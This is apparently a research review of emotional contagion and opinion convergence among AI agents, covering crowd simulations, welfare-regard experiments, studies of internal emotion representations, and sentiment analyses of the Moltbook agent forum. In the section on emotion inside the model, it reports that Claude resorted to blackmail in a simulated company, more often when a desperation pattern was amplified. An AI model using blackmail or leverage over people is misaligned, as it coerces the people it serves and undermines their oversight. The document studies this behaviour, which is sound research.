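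Angry agents didn't always make others angry. Durupinar put angry provocateurs in a crowd of 18 trying to get through a narrow gate. When the crowd was disagreeable, the share of appraisals with angry expressions rose from 31% with no provocateurs to 54% with four. In an ordinary crowd, anger rose only from 8% to 14%, while fear rose from 30% to 45%. The provocateurs' behaviour affected the ordinary agents, but most of them didn't become angry. A measure based only on valence and arousal would miss this difference, because anger and fear are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions.

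### The same crowd on another model

When Durupinar ran the lane simulation on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, no agent beyond the original four panicked in any of 20 runs, whereas a wave of panic formed in every Gemini run. The original four calmed down, showing alarm in 3% of appraisals compared with 98% for Gemini, so their neighbours had almost no alarm to react to.

GPT-4o-mini may not resist other agents' alarm, since it returned a clearly unpleasant and excited state (valence −0.49, arousal 0.56) when given a scene full of alarmed people. But it mostly ignored the personality descriptions, and the experiment relied on the four agents' neuroticism to keep them alarmed. Llama 3.1 8B responded much as Gemini did in the single-agent tests but was too slow to run a crowd. The detailed results about speed, plateau and personality therefore all come from one model.

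The prompt limits what these results can show about other agents. It has the model role-play one person in a moving crowd, gives that person's current valence and arousal, and includes the instruction "Update your feeling". The model can decide how much the others affect that feeling, if at all, but it can't leave emotion out, because its reply must contain two numbers for the new feeling. The simulation therefore measures what Gemini writes for a character who has been assigned emotions, whereas an agent fixing a bug receives no such instructions. Durupinar says that the results are neither evidence that agents experience emotions nor a validated model of human crowds.

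### Comforting a distressed agent

A more realistic setting uses agents that were never told to have feelings. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether models treat other models as though they could be helped or harmed. In one environment, an agent works on a software ticket with a deadline and can read a forum on which a second agent is failing at a hard mathematical proof. The second agent's prompt describes a bad day and asks it to be candid about how things are going. Nobody tells the first agent about the second or asks it to help.

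In another environment, the model manages a subagent (an agent it has delegated work to) while an automated reviewer insults the subagent. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 sessions. The peer column counts comfort or praise, and the subagent column counts comfort only.

| Responding model | Supported a struggling peer | Comforted its own subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 69% |
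| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 30% | 34% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 1% |

For Claude, Gemini and GPT together, the rates of support are 14% for a peer and 43% for a subagent. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may have a sense of responsibility that a peer lacks. The settings also differ, because a manager has to write to its subagent anyway to pass on instructions, while an agent on a forum can ignore a stranger. Claude wrote to the struggling peer in only 32% of sessions, and roughly half of those sessions included support. Most hostile comments on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, also get no reply, according to *MoltNet* (2026).

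To test the effect of distress itself, Cassel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a single decision. Claude had about 12 minutes left and needed all of them for its own ticket. It had received one message from an agent working on the proof, and could either reply or continue its own work. They tested five versions of the message, 150 times each.

| Distress | What the other agent wrote, in summary | Claude replied |
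|---|---|---|
| None | Making steady progress | 1.3% |
| Mild | Slower than hoped, but sees a path | 0.0% |
| Moderate | Not getting anywhere, regrouping | 0.7% |
| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated, doubts it can finish | 94.7% |
| Extreme | Stuck, exhausted, demoralised, feels it is failing | 100.0% |

Emotion may not be the main cause of the large jump between moderate and high. Cassel and colleagues had another model rate the five messages for distress from 0 to 3, and it gave both the moderate and the high version a 2. The messages also differ in practical content. An agent that is regrouping still has a plan, while one that has been stuck for hours and doubts it can finish probably needs help. A sixth message that stated the same facts without any feeling would show whether the emotion or the practical content matters. Each level also had only one wording, so the 150 decisions are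 stronger evidence about the effect of that wording than about distress in general.

The forced choice probably inflates the rates too. In the live sessions, where Claude had to notice the forum posts and decide whether to write, it supported the struggling peer 15% of the time and offered help 3% of the time.

An agent that comforts another responds to its emotion without taking it on. Gemini told a struggling peer that its proof "sounds brutal" and not to feel bad, since some proofs take a huge amount of time, but it expressed no distress about its own work. If anything, answering despair with encouragement moves an agent's tone away from the sender's.

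An agent can also pass on emotional language without adopting it. In one session, Gemini forwarded the reviewer's insults word for word to a GPT-5.5 subagent, inside a routine instruction to tidy up some commits. Someone tracing emotional words from message to message would record this as spread, although Gemini's own words were neutral.

The responding agents were supposed to post a short status update every 10 to 15 minutes, and these updates would be useful for detecting real contagion. Cassel and colleagues measured only how the agents treated the struggling peer, so their results don't show whether the updates became gloomier.

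### Emotion inside the model

Research on the internal workings of models offers a possible mechanism. In a 2026 paper, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning patterns of internal activity that grow stronger when the text involves a particular emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that Sofroniew's team found 171 of these patterns, for states such as curiosity, frustration and desperation.

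These patterns affect what the model does. The researchers tested this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the patterns while the model runs. In a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases without steering. Strengthening the pattern for desperation and weakening the one for calm raised this to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to 0%.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the main dimensions of the patterns in the same work roughly match valence and arousal, the two that Durupinar used. The model also has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's.

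When an agent reads a desperate message, its representation of the other speaker's desperation should become stronger, since the patterns track the emotional content of a conversation. This would let the agent recognise the emotion and reply suitably. For contagion, the desperation would also have to carry over to the separate representation for the present speaker when the agent starts writing, and by enough to change its output. Steering shows that a strong enough change affects output, but researchers imposed that change from outside, so the results don't show how much a peer's message changes the same patterns.

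A peer's message reaches an agent through its context, so it is more like emotion prompting than steering. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes emotion prompting, which puts an emotion into the text (for instance, by telling the model that it is happy today), from steering, which changes the model's internal representations. A single line from a peer may have far less effect than either.

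Even a strong present-speaker pattern would be ambiguous. *Functional Emotion Without Character* reports that the patterns for the present speaker overlap with patterns from third-person stories. An agent writing dialogue for a frightened character might therefore show much the same activity as one whose own posts had turned fearful.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these patterns are emotions even in the functional sense that Sofroniew and colleagues intend. They argue that the neural activity behind a human emotion varies from one occasion to the next, so a consistent pattern for fear looks more like a learned concept of fear. They also argue that emotions reorganise how a person thinks for as long as they last, by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, whereas Claude's patterns only alter its output as any other part of the context would.

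Their second argument is based on how such models are built, not on a measurement. A language model's attention varies with its text, so researchers could test whether an active fear pattern narrows it. Their objection matters little for expressed affect, because if a learned concept of fear can make an agent's messages more fearful, tone can spread between agents without any of them having an emotion. The objection is more relevant to how long the change would last. If nothing beyond the text sustains the state, an agent should lose a mood it caught from another agent when its context is cleared, unless it saved the gloomy message or its own gloomy notes to a file.

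Measuring such a shift would need some care, because a pattern of internal activity may reflect sad words in the peer's message as well as the emotion in the agent's own reply. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, deals with a similar problem by using input texts without emotion words and guiding the model to express different emotions. Any difference in internal activity should then come from the emotion the model is expressing.

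### Effects on an agent's own work

The practical worry about contagion is that one agent's despair might make other agents work worse. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) tests part of this by giving teams of software agents 78 combinations of personality and emotion profiles and running them with four models on 659 programming and code-review tasks. When all members of a team had the same profile, teams with the best profile solved 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points more of the programming tasks at the first attempt than teams with the worst, depending on the model. Agents with a fearful profile revised their work more, often unnecessarily, and used more text without consistently doing better.

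An emotion in an agent's standing instruction can therefore change its work. But the experimenters assigned these emotions, and no agent caught one from another agent. The gap is also between the extremes of many profiles, which exaggerates the typical effect, and some of those profiles describe personality rather than emotion.

A direct test would give an agent an ordinary task along with a distressed message from a peer, a calm message with the same facts, or no message. The researcher would measure the tone of the agent's later posts about its own work and how often it completed the task. Comparing the distressed and calm versions would separate the effect of emotion from that of bad news. Clearing the context halfway through would show whether any change outlasted the message.

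Such a test needs many runs. Suppose agents complete 50% of their tasks after the calm message and 43% after the distressed one. That difference is about the size of the smaller of the two gaps between assigned profiles, and the researcher would need roughly 800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A change in tone might be easier to detect, because tone can be measured in every post rather than once per task.

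## Sentiment in the reply chains of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

The agents in these simulations and tests read what a researcher gave them. Researchers have also studied the records of public forums, where thousands of agents with different owners read and answer each other. Most of this research concerns Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and copies Reddit's layout, with topic communities (called submolts), threaded comments and votes. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post.

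### How agents post and who controls them

According to altsoph's blog post *Moltbook Anatomy*, written in the forum's first days, Matt Schlicht created the site. It claimed 1.5 million agents when it held only 80,473 posts, about one for every 19 agents.

An owner registers an agent by pointing it to a public file of instructions, and usually posts on social media to prove ownership. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that the agent then visits the forum on a schedule and posts, comments and votes without needing approval for each action. The owner controls it mainly through a standing instruction that describes its identity, interests and style.

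In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected OpenClaw, the software that runs most Moltbook agents. Every 30 minutes to four hours, OpenClaw wakes the agent and downloads the forum's current instructions, which include directions to "upvote generously" and to put engaging with others ahead of writing new posts. In the agent they examined, the context held about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) of fixed material before any post arrived, and a post of typical length adds less than 1% to that. The agent keeps what it reads on the forum only if it writes a note to a file.

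Dube and colleagues conclude that an agent's own files and instructions shape its writing far more than its peers do. The small share of the context taken up by peers' writing is weak evidence for this, since one line from an invented peer can change a model's answer. The agents' lack of memory is stronger evidence, because it limits how long an agent could keep a tone it picked up from a post.

Owners can tell their agents what to post on Moltbook, so not all of its content comes from agents acting alone. Dube and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found signs of human influence in 54.8% of agents and attributed 32% of all comments to four accounts. In their own data, the most active 1% of 47,379 agents (about 470 accounts) wrote 76% of all posts and comments. An average over all comments therefore mostly describes a few hundred accounts. The public archives generally don't record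 which model an account runs on or what its owner told it.

### The tone of posts and replies

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, examined whether negative tone passes from a message to its replies. They used an archive that copies Moltbook's public messages without interfering with them. The archive covers 27 January to 6 May 2026 and contains 2,894,804 posts from 177,496 agents and 1,479,965 comments from 20,309 agents.

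A classifier, a smaller language model built for sorting Twitter messages, labelled each text negative, neutral or positive. Ben chaabane and colleagues had first compared four such classifiers on 300 Moltbook texts with human-checked labels. The best one matched 84% of these labels and the runner-up 62%, so about one label in six is probably wrong. Random errors would make messages and their replies look less similar than they are, while errors shared by a message and its reply would make them look more similar. Shared errors could occur if a reply quoted the words that misled the classifier in the original message.

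Posts were 8.0% negative, 79.8% neutral and 12.2% positive. Comments were more emotional, at 19.6% negative, 53.8% neutral and 26.6% positive. Negative posts drew an average of 1.54 comments each, 3.6 times the average of 0.43 for neutral posts, while positive posts drew 0.38. As a result, the 8% of posts that were negative attracted 24% of the comments. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of the forum's first nine days, similarly found that posts that tried to manipulate other agents got six times the engagement of normal ones.

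The ratio of 3.6 may overstate how much negativity attracts replies. In the month that *MoltNet* covers, 57% of posts were machine-readable token-trading messages. A classifier would probably label these neutral, and they give other agents little to answer. If half of the neutral posts in the longer archive were like this and drew no comments, the rest would average 0.86 comments and the ratio would fall to 1.8.

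### Two readings of one table

Ben chaabane and colleagues paired each comment with its parent, the post or comment it answered, to see what tone the replies took. Each row of the table shows how replies to one kind of parent divide by tone.

| Parent's tone | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
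| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

More than half of the replies to negative messages are neutral, and fewer than a third are negative. Ben chaabane and colleagues describe this as negative attention followed by neutralisation and argue that agent networks may dampen emotional extremes.

The other interpretation comes from the researchers' own control. They randomly shuffled the tones of the replies among the parent messages, which breaks any link between a message's tone and its reply's tone but keeps the overall mix of tones. The next table compares the real replies to negative parent messages with the shuffled ones.

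| Reply to a negative parent | Observed | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| Positive | 17.0% | 26.7% |

Replies to negative messages are negative about 10 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and there are too many replies for sampling error to explain the difference. A reply is 1.5 times as likely to be negative when its parent is negative.

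The two readings are consistent. Most replies to a negative message aren't negative, but a negative message still makes a negative reply more likely than usual.

The shuffled figures give less support to the word "neutralisation". The share of neutral replies to a negative parent is almost exactly what random pairing produces. Neutral is the most common tone for a comment on Moltbook, whatever the comment answers. Compared with random pairing, the share of negative replies to a negative parent is about 10 points higher, and the share of positive replies is lower by about the same amount.

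Ben chaabane and colleagues set three criteria in advance for recovery from negativity. Negative replies to negative parents should stay below 50%, neutral replies should exceed 50%, and moves from negative to positive should be more common than moves from positive to negative. The real data met all three, but so did the shuffled data, with 19.6% negative replies, 53.7% neutral replies, and about 1.4 moves from negative to positive for every move from positive to negative (1.5 in the real data). The criteria therefore can't distinguish a forum that dampens negativity from one where replies are unrelated to their parents.

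Replies match positive tone more strongly than negative tone. Among replies to a positive parent, 45.1% are positive, about 18 percentage points above the shuffled level. This could be contagion of positive emotion, or the replies could be polite answers to greetings.

The most active accounts contribute a lot to the negative matching. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active 10% of agents, the share of negative replies to negative parents fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. They don't report a new shuffled baseline, and the overall share of negative comments may also have fallen, so it's unclear how much of the 10-point excess remains.

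### Following a chain of replies

The first table can be used to work out how long a negative start would matter. Suppose that each reply depends only on the tone of the message it answers, and that the percentages are the same at every point in a thread. If a share *n* of messages at one step are negative, *u* neutral and *p* positive, then the negative share at the next step is

0.297*n* + 0.174*u* + 0.113*p*

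The first reply to a negative post is negative 29.7% of the time, neutral 53.4% and positive 17.0%. Applying the formula to these shares gives a 20.0% chance that the second reply is negative (0.297 × 0.297 + 0.174 × 0.534 + 0.113 × 0.170). Applying it again gives 18.2% for the third. The table below compares this chain with one that starts from a positive post.

| Position in the chain | Negative share after a negative post | Negative share after a positive post |
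|---|---|---|
| First reply | 29.7% | 11.3% |
| Second reply | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Third reply | 18.2% | 17.3% |

On these assumptions, the two chains differ by less than a percentage point after three replies, and both approach 17.7%. By then the original post has almost no effect, even though each reply still leans towards its parent's sentiment.

The archive allows a partial check of those assumptions. Applying the table for one step to the real mix of first replies (19.6% negative, 52.8% neutral, 27.7% positive) gives a predicted mix of 18.1% negative, 51.9% neutral and 30.0% positive. The actual later replies, meaning all those that answer another comment, were 19.9% negative, 60.9% neutral and 19.2% positive. They were far less often positive than predicted and somewhat more often negative.

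In the table, 87% of the pairs are replies to posts, so it gives little information about exchanges deeper in a thread. The comments that drew an answer may also differ from those that didn't. Threads on Moltbook do become more neutral after the first reply, as Ben chaabane and colleagues report, but this is because the share of positive messages falls, while the negative share hardly changes.

Long chains are also rare. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 93.5% of comments got no reply in the forum's first three and a half days. In the 23 days that Dube and colleagues studied, 94.7% of comments answered a post directly, and fewer than one in a thousand were three or more levels deep. The third reply in the worked chain would therefore rarely occur.

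### From one day to the next

Negativity could also spread across the whole forum, with negative posts one day leading agents to write more negative comments the next. Ben chaabane and colleagues scored each text −1, 0 or +1 and averaged the scores for each day. The average score of a day's posts had a correlation of 0.550 with that of the same day's comments and 0.540 with that of the next day's comments. The researchers had expected the next-day correlation to be higher if negativity spread as it does among people, so they saw little evidence of delayed spread.

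The test is weak because a slowly changing average would make the two correlations nearly equal. If Tuesday's posts resemble Monday's, Monday's posts will predict Tuesday's comments almost as well as Tuesday's posts do, whether or not any agent influenced another. To distinguish influence from a slowly changing average, the researchers would have to test whether Monday's posts improve the prediction after accounting for Tuesday's posts.

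The forum's mood seems to have changed slowly. Ben chaabane and colleagues looked at the 10% of days with the most negative posts, when the average score was −0.079. The score was −0.074 a day later and −0.071 three days later, so it had recovered less than a tenth of the way to the whole-period average of +0.011. They call this short-run dampening, but "a run of bad days" describes it at least as well. They also warn that the worst day, 1 May, fell too near the end of the archive to show a full recovery.

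Any emotional contagion between agents would probably come and go within a day, because an OpenClaw agent wakes several times a day and forgets the posts it has read unless it takes notes. A daily average of sentiment would miss an agent that picked up a tone at noon and lost it by evening.

### Conflict, fear and flat prose

*MoltNet* reports that hostility spreads on Moltbook, which seems to contradict the finding of neutralisation. A language model, GPT-5.1-nano, classified each text by whether it contained open antagonism towards another agent. After a hostile post, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile comment, 25.9% of the replies were hostile, compared with 11.1% after other comments.

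The two studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Both find that a hostile or negative message makes a similar reply more likely, although 74% of replies to hostile comments weren't hostile and 70% of replies to negative messages weren't negative. The effect is larger for hostility. Hostile replies are nearly four times as common after a hostile post, while negative replies are only 1.7 times as common after a negative message as after a neutral one.

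A difference in that direction makes sense, because "negative" includes complaints about things like a broken tool, which give the reader no reason to complain too, while an insult is aimed at somebody who may answer it. The studies also checked their labels differently. *MoltNet* tested its judge on recognising token-trading posts, not hostility, so the accuracy of its hostility labels is unknown.

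Dube and colleagues used a classifier with seven labels (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral). Between 68% and 76% of direct replies were neutral, whatever the emotion of the post. Among the rest, fear was the most common emotion in replies to every kind of post except joyful ones. Of the non-neutral replies to fearful posts, 47.8% expressed fear and 22.9% expressed joy. Fear therefore made up roughly 11% to 15% of all replies to fearful posts.

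Fear made up 47.8% of the non-neutral replies to fearful posts, but it also made up 43.0% of all non-neutral comments, so the difference of about 5 points does not suggest strong contagion. Joy made up 43.2% of the non-neutral replies to joyful posts, about 17 points above its 26.3% share of non-neutral text on the forum. As in the three-tone data, replies matched positive emotion more strongly than negative emotion.

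The classifier's "fear" label may also be unreliable. The classifier agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 50.5% of 200 posts and 63.6% of 200 comments. Dube and colleagues think it mistakes hedged, uncertain writing for fear. In an audit of about 210 posts that it had labelled fearful, existential anxiety was the largest category, at 19.5%, while concrete technical risks accounted for 6.2%. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember".

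Dube and colleagues trace such posts to OpenClaw's standard files, which include a statement that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that the files are its memory. The files also include instructions to welcome newcomers warmly. This shared cause makes influence hard to identify, because two agents with the same files may both write about losing their memories, and one may greet the other, without either having changed the other's tone. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspecting one agent's files, and nobody removed the sentence about memory to see whether the fear went away.

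Hasan and Shahid (2026), in *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, covered nearly the same weeks and found fear comparatively rare. Their classifier had 28 labels, including curiosity, confusion and nervousness, so it could label a hesitant sentence as something other than fear. Neutral was by far the most common label in profiles, posts and comments. The data are limited because they translated foreign-language texts by machine and could process only about a third of the comments.

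Hasan and Shahid also sorted agents by comparing the emotions in the agents' profiles, in posts and in the agents' comments. The largest group they could classify was "stimulus-driven", meaning their comments were closer in tone to the posts than to their profiles. This may not show influence, because most posts and comments are neutral, so their average tones will often be close by default. They didn't compare their results with shuffled pairs of posts and comments, which would show how much of the closeness is due to chance.

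Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities, including philosophy, trading and offmychest, with Reddit communities of the same names. They measured the share of words in emotional categories. The table gives the main results in words per hundred.

| Kind of word | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts | Moltbook comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emotional words | 4.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
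| Positive | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Negative | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Moltbook posts had 44% fewer emotional words than Reddit posts, and 64% fewer negative ones. Goyal and colleagues call the agents' language emotionally flattened, and they found the largest differences in the offmychest community. The gap was widest for angry words, which were about 80% less common in both posts and comments. Worry is more common than anger on Moltbook, and agents used anxious words in comments as often as people did.

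This is compatible with *MoltNet*'s finding that agents were more positive than people on Reddit. Positive words are rarer on Moltbook than on Reddit, and negative words are much rarer. In posts, agents used about three positive words for every negative one, and people used about one and a half. A judge that gives each text a single label would then label more of the agents' texts positive, while a count of emotional words would make them look flat.

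Agents also write in a positive tone outside Moltbook. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had agents continue real Reddit discussions and found the agents more positive and less toxic than the people. Moltbook was even more positive. One likely cause is training that favours polite answers, which would affect both messages and replies.

### Why the results differ

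The table sets the five main studies side by side.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Material | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | 27 January to 6 May | 2.89 million posts, 1.48 million comments | Three tones |
| *MoltNet* | 27 January to 28 February | 1.04 million posts, 3.16 million comments | Hostility, three tones and kinds of emotion |
| Dube and colleagues | 27 January to 18 February | 0.36 million posts, 2.83 million comments | Seven emotions |
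| Hasan and Shahid | 27 January to 8 February | 0.75 million posts, 1.05 million comments | 28 emotions |
| Goyal and colleagues | 27 January to 9 February | 73,899 posts and comments in five communities | Emotional words |

The studies disagree mostly because they use different measures. A text can be negative without being hostile, and one classifier may label it "fearful" while another labels it "curious". The samples also differ a great deal. Ben chaabane and colleagues used an archive that runs ten weeks longer than *MoltNet*'s but has fewer than half as many comments, so it must be missing many. If it missed comments more often in busy threads, for example, the replies it recorded could differ in tone from those it missed. Dube and colleagues collected posts from only the 100 largest communities.

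The period each study covers matters because the forum changed quickly. Four of the five studies end in February, when Moltbook was at most a month old. *MoltNet* found that token traders posted more than 350,000 messages on 9 February alone, the day after Hasan and Shahid's data end. The lowest daily score in the longest archive came in May, after the other four studies had ended.

These results don't settle whether agents pick up each other's tone less readily than people do. Ben chaabane and colleagues suggest that agent networks may be less emotionally contagious than human ones, but they didn't run the same analysis on a human forum. For people, they rely on earlier research, such as the Facebook experiment on emotional posts. Reddit's comments have more than twice Moltbook's share of negative words, so a larger share of replies to negative posts there would probably be negative even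 without any influence between users. A fair comparison would use the excess over shuffled pairs on both forums.

### What an archive of messages leaves out

A message and its reply are usually about the same subject, and that alone can make their tones match. A thread about failed logins, for example, will contain words like "error" and "broken" throughout. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that 22% of Moltbook posts were about building and fixing software, including failed logins, and 31% were reflections on the agents' own consciousness and autonomy.

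Topic could account for the entire 10-point excess. Suppose that a quarter of threads are about gloomy subjects, where 44% of messages are negative whoever writes them, and that in the other three quarters only 11.5% are. No message affects any other. About 19.6% of all messages are then negative, as in the shuffled data. But 56% of the negative messages come from the gloomy threads, so the chance that a reply to a negative message is also negative is

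0.56 × 44% + 0.44 × 11.5% = 29.7%

This equals the observed figure. The numbers are invented to show that topic would be enough to produce it, and nobody has shown that Moltbook's threads divide this way. Shuffling can't rule out this explanation, because it moves replies between subjects as well as between parents. Shuffling only within a subject would be a better test. Comparing each agent's replies to negative messages with its other replies would also be better, because it would remove the effect of habitually gloomy agents seeking out gloomy threads. Ben chaabane and colleagues recommend agent-level analysis for future work.

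A reply's tone is also a poor guide to what the reply does. Ben chaabane and colleagues note that a neutral reply may be helpful, evasive or bland. Dube and colleagues classified 47.9% of comments as formulaic, such as stock praise and advertising, so many neutral replies may hardly engage with the message. Negative replies are ambiguous too. A sympathetic reply, such as Gemini's remark that a peer's proof "sounds brutal", could be classified as negative and counted as the spread of negative sentiment.

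Finally, most exposure leaves no record. *MoltNet* found that 65.6% of posts had no comments, but those posts may still have had many readers. In the longest archive, 177,496 agents posted and only 20,309 commented. An agent might read a despairing post without replying, then write a gloomier post of its own or a gloomier message to its owner. The new post would appear in the archive with no link to the post that influenced it, and the message would not appear at all.

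## What agents converge on when left to talk to each other

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose which wrong answer to introduce or which agent would be frightened. Agents can also end up with the same opinions, habits or moods when nobody introduces them. The similarity is then harder to explain, because there is usually no comparison group of agents that were kept apart.

### Two copies of one model

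The simplest case is a conversation between two copies of the same model with no task. Anthropic ran such conversations for the system card, or safety report, of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Researchers told the copies little more than that they could do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

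Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average. The company called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points, and reported seeing it in other Claude models. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role.

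One explanation is mutual amplification, in which each copy matches the other's warmth and adds a little more. The other is a shared disposition, meaning that each copy already leans towards this kind of talk. A simple model shows how the two could work together. Suppose a scale runs from 0 for ordinary prose to 10 for pure mysticism, and each reply keeps 90% of the tone of the message it answers and adds 0.5 of its own:

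next tone = 0.9 · previous tone + 0.5

A copy that answers a person who always writes ordinary prose will stay at 0.5, which nobody would notice. Two copies that start at 0 and answer each other reach 3.3 after ten replies and 4.8 after thirty. If the copies added nothing of their own, the tone would stay at 0 however closely they matched each other. In this model, the copies' disposition determines which way the tone shifts, and the exchange determines how far.

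Because both copies are the same model, the conversation is close to one model reading and continuing its own text, and the second copy may not matter as a separate party. A useful control would be to have a single copy write thirty entries alone, with each entry left in its context. If it drifted as far, the two-copy result would be weak evidence of social influence. Pairing the model with scripted neutral replies would show how strong its own tendency to drift is, and pairing it with another company's model would show whether the drift needs a partner with the same tendency.

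### Religions and templates on Moltbook

Similar themes appeared on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* reports that the agents developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. Statements favourable to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1.

The same agents hardly talked to each other. Reciprocity was 4.1%, and 88.8% of comments were shallow. *MoltNet*, which counts pairs of agents that comment on each other, found a rate of 2.9%. They are therefore unlikely to have arrived at a religion in five days through discussion. They may have drawn on the same stories about new societies in their training data, or their owners may have suggested the idea.

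*MoltNet* also looked for norms within Moltbook's submolts. For each of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, the researchers used a program to group the posts by meaning. A language model then read the ten posts nearest the centre of each group and judged whether they followed a clear shared pattern. It found one in 406 of 861 groups, and 130 submolts (68.8%) had at least one such group.

This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds. The ten posts nearest the centre of a group are the most typical ones, so they tend to look alike in any collection of text. A single prolific account that reuses one format could also produce a "norm". The study pooled a month of posts, so it shows that patterns existed but not that agents' posts became more alike. The researchers checked the language model's judgements against a simple text search for token-trading posts, and the two agreed almost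 perfectly. But those posts follow a fixed machine-readable format, which is the easiest kind of pattern to recognise.

The reaction to those trading posts is better evidence of a shared standard. The trading posts flooded the forum in February, and agents in 90 submolts devoted to other subjects wrote about them. Of 886 posts about them, 305 (34%) were complaints, for instance that the forum no longer contained any real conversation. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had received trading posts and in 30 of the 60 that had not.

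The agents may have learned to object from one another, or each may have reacted separately to the same flood of trading posts. A model trained on human forums has read many complaints about spam, so it could object without seeing other agents do so. Agents also complained in submolts that received no trading posts, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because members of those submolts could see the posts elsewhere on the site.

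### Whether the forum changes the agents

If agents influence each other durably, an agent's later posts should differ from its earlier ones in a way that depends on whom it met. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this on Moltbook by converting each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half and calculated

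change = similarity(late posts, forum average) − similarity(early posts, forum average)

An agent whose similarity to the forum average rose from 0.40 to 0.45 would score +0.05. The scores centred on zero, so agents were as likely to move away from the average as towards it. Agents that posted more changed less.

Li and colleagues also ran two tests for more specific kinds of influence. In the first, they divided an agent's posts into consecutive blocks of about ten and checked whether the next block moved towards the posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. It didn't, and the results were the same when the votes were randomly shuffled. In the second, they compared about 20 posts before and after an agent commented on somebody else's post. The agent's later posts moved no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

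After the first few days, the average meaning of each day's posts on the forum barely changed, although individual posts stayed very different from one another. The similarity between each post and its ten nearest neighbours rose over the first three days and then stopped rising. Some of that rise would happen even if the agents did not influence one another, because posts have closer neighbours on days with more posts.

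Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes about seems to come from its underlying model or initial prompt. Their tests support this for lasting changes of subject but could easily miss short-lived influence, because most Moltbook agents forget what they read unless they take notes, and a block of 20 posts may cover days. The tests also measure the overall meaning of posts, so an agent could adopt a peer's opinion or mood about its usual subject with little effect on the results.

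*MoltNet* appears to contradict them. It compared 9,214 agents' posts with their profile descriptions before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents moved away from their profiles. The researchers interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

The finding lacks a control like the shuffled votes. The similarity between agents' writing and their profiles fell with time alone, from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven, so some decline would follow any date the researchers picked. The trading craze may also have contributed, since trading posts made up more than half of the dataset and have little to do with most profiles. Both studies used the same program to represent meaning, so their results probably differ because they used different controls and asked different questions, since an agent can drift from its profile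 without moving towards whatever earned it votes.

*MoltNet*'s claim that votes make agents post more has a similar weakness. It measures the share of an agent's posts that come after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents and fell to about 35% for those in the middle. If an agent has *n* posts and the most upvoted one falls at a random position, the expected share is

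(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

This is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49% for one with fifty, so the middle figure could be due to chance. Only the most popular agents clearly exceed chance. Those agents might be popular because they were becoming more active anyway.

### Gossip that nobody disputes

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compares how opinions develop on Moltbook and on PTT, a large bulletin board used by people in Taiwan. It defines gossip as talk that judges a specific person or agent outside the conversation. A language model applied this definition to 1,500 random posts from each forum and found gossip in 35.4% of PTT posts and 2.5% of Moltbook posts (5.8% excluding token-trading posts). About two-thirds of the agents' gossip concerned other agents, and 22% concerned their own human operators.

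The researchers then classified each reply to a gossip post as agreeing with the original judgement, challenging it, adding something neutral or asking for details.

| Measure | PTT (people) | Moltbook (agents) |
|---|---|---|
| First reply agrees | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| First reply challenges | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| Thread contains a challenge, at least one usable reply | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Thread contains a challenge, at least three usable replies | 65.5% | 27.8% |
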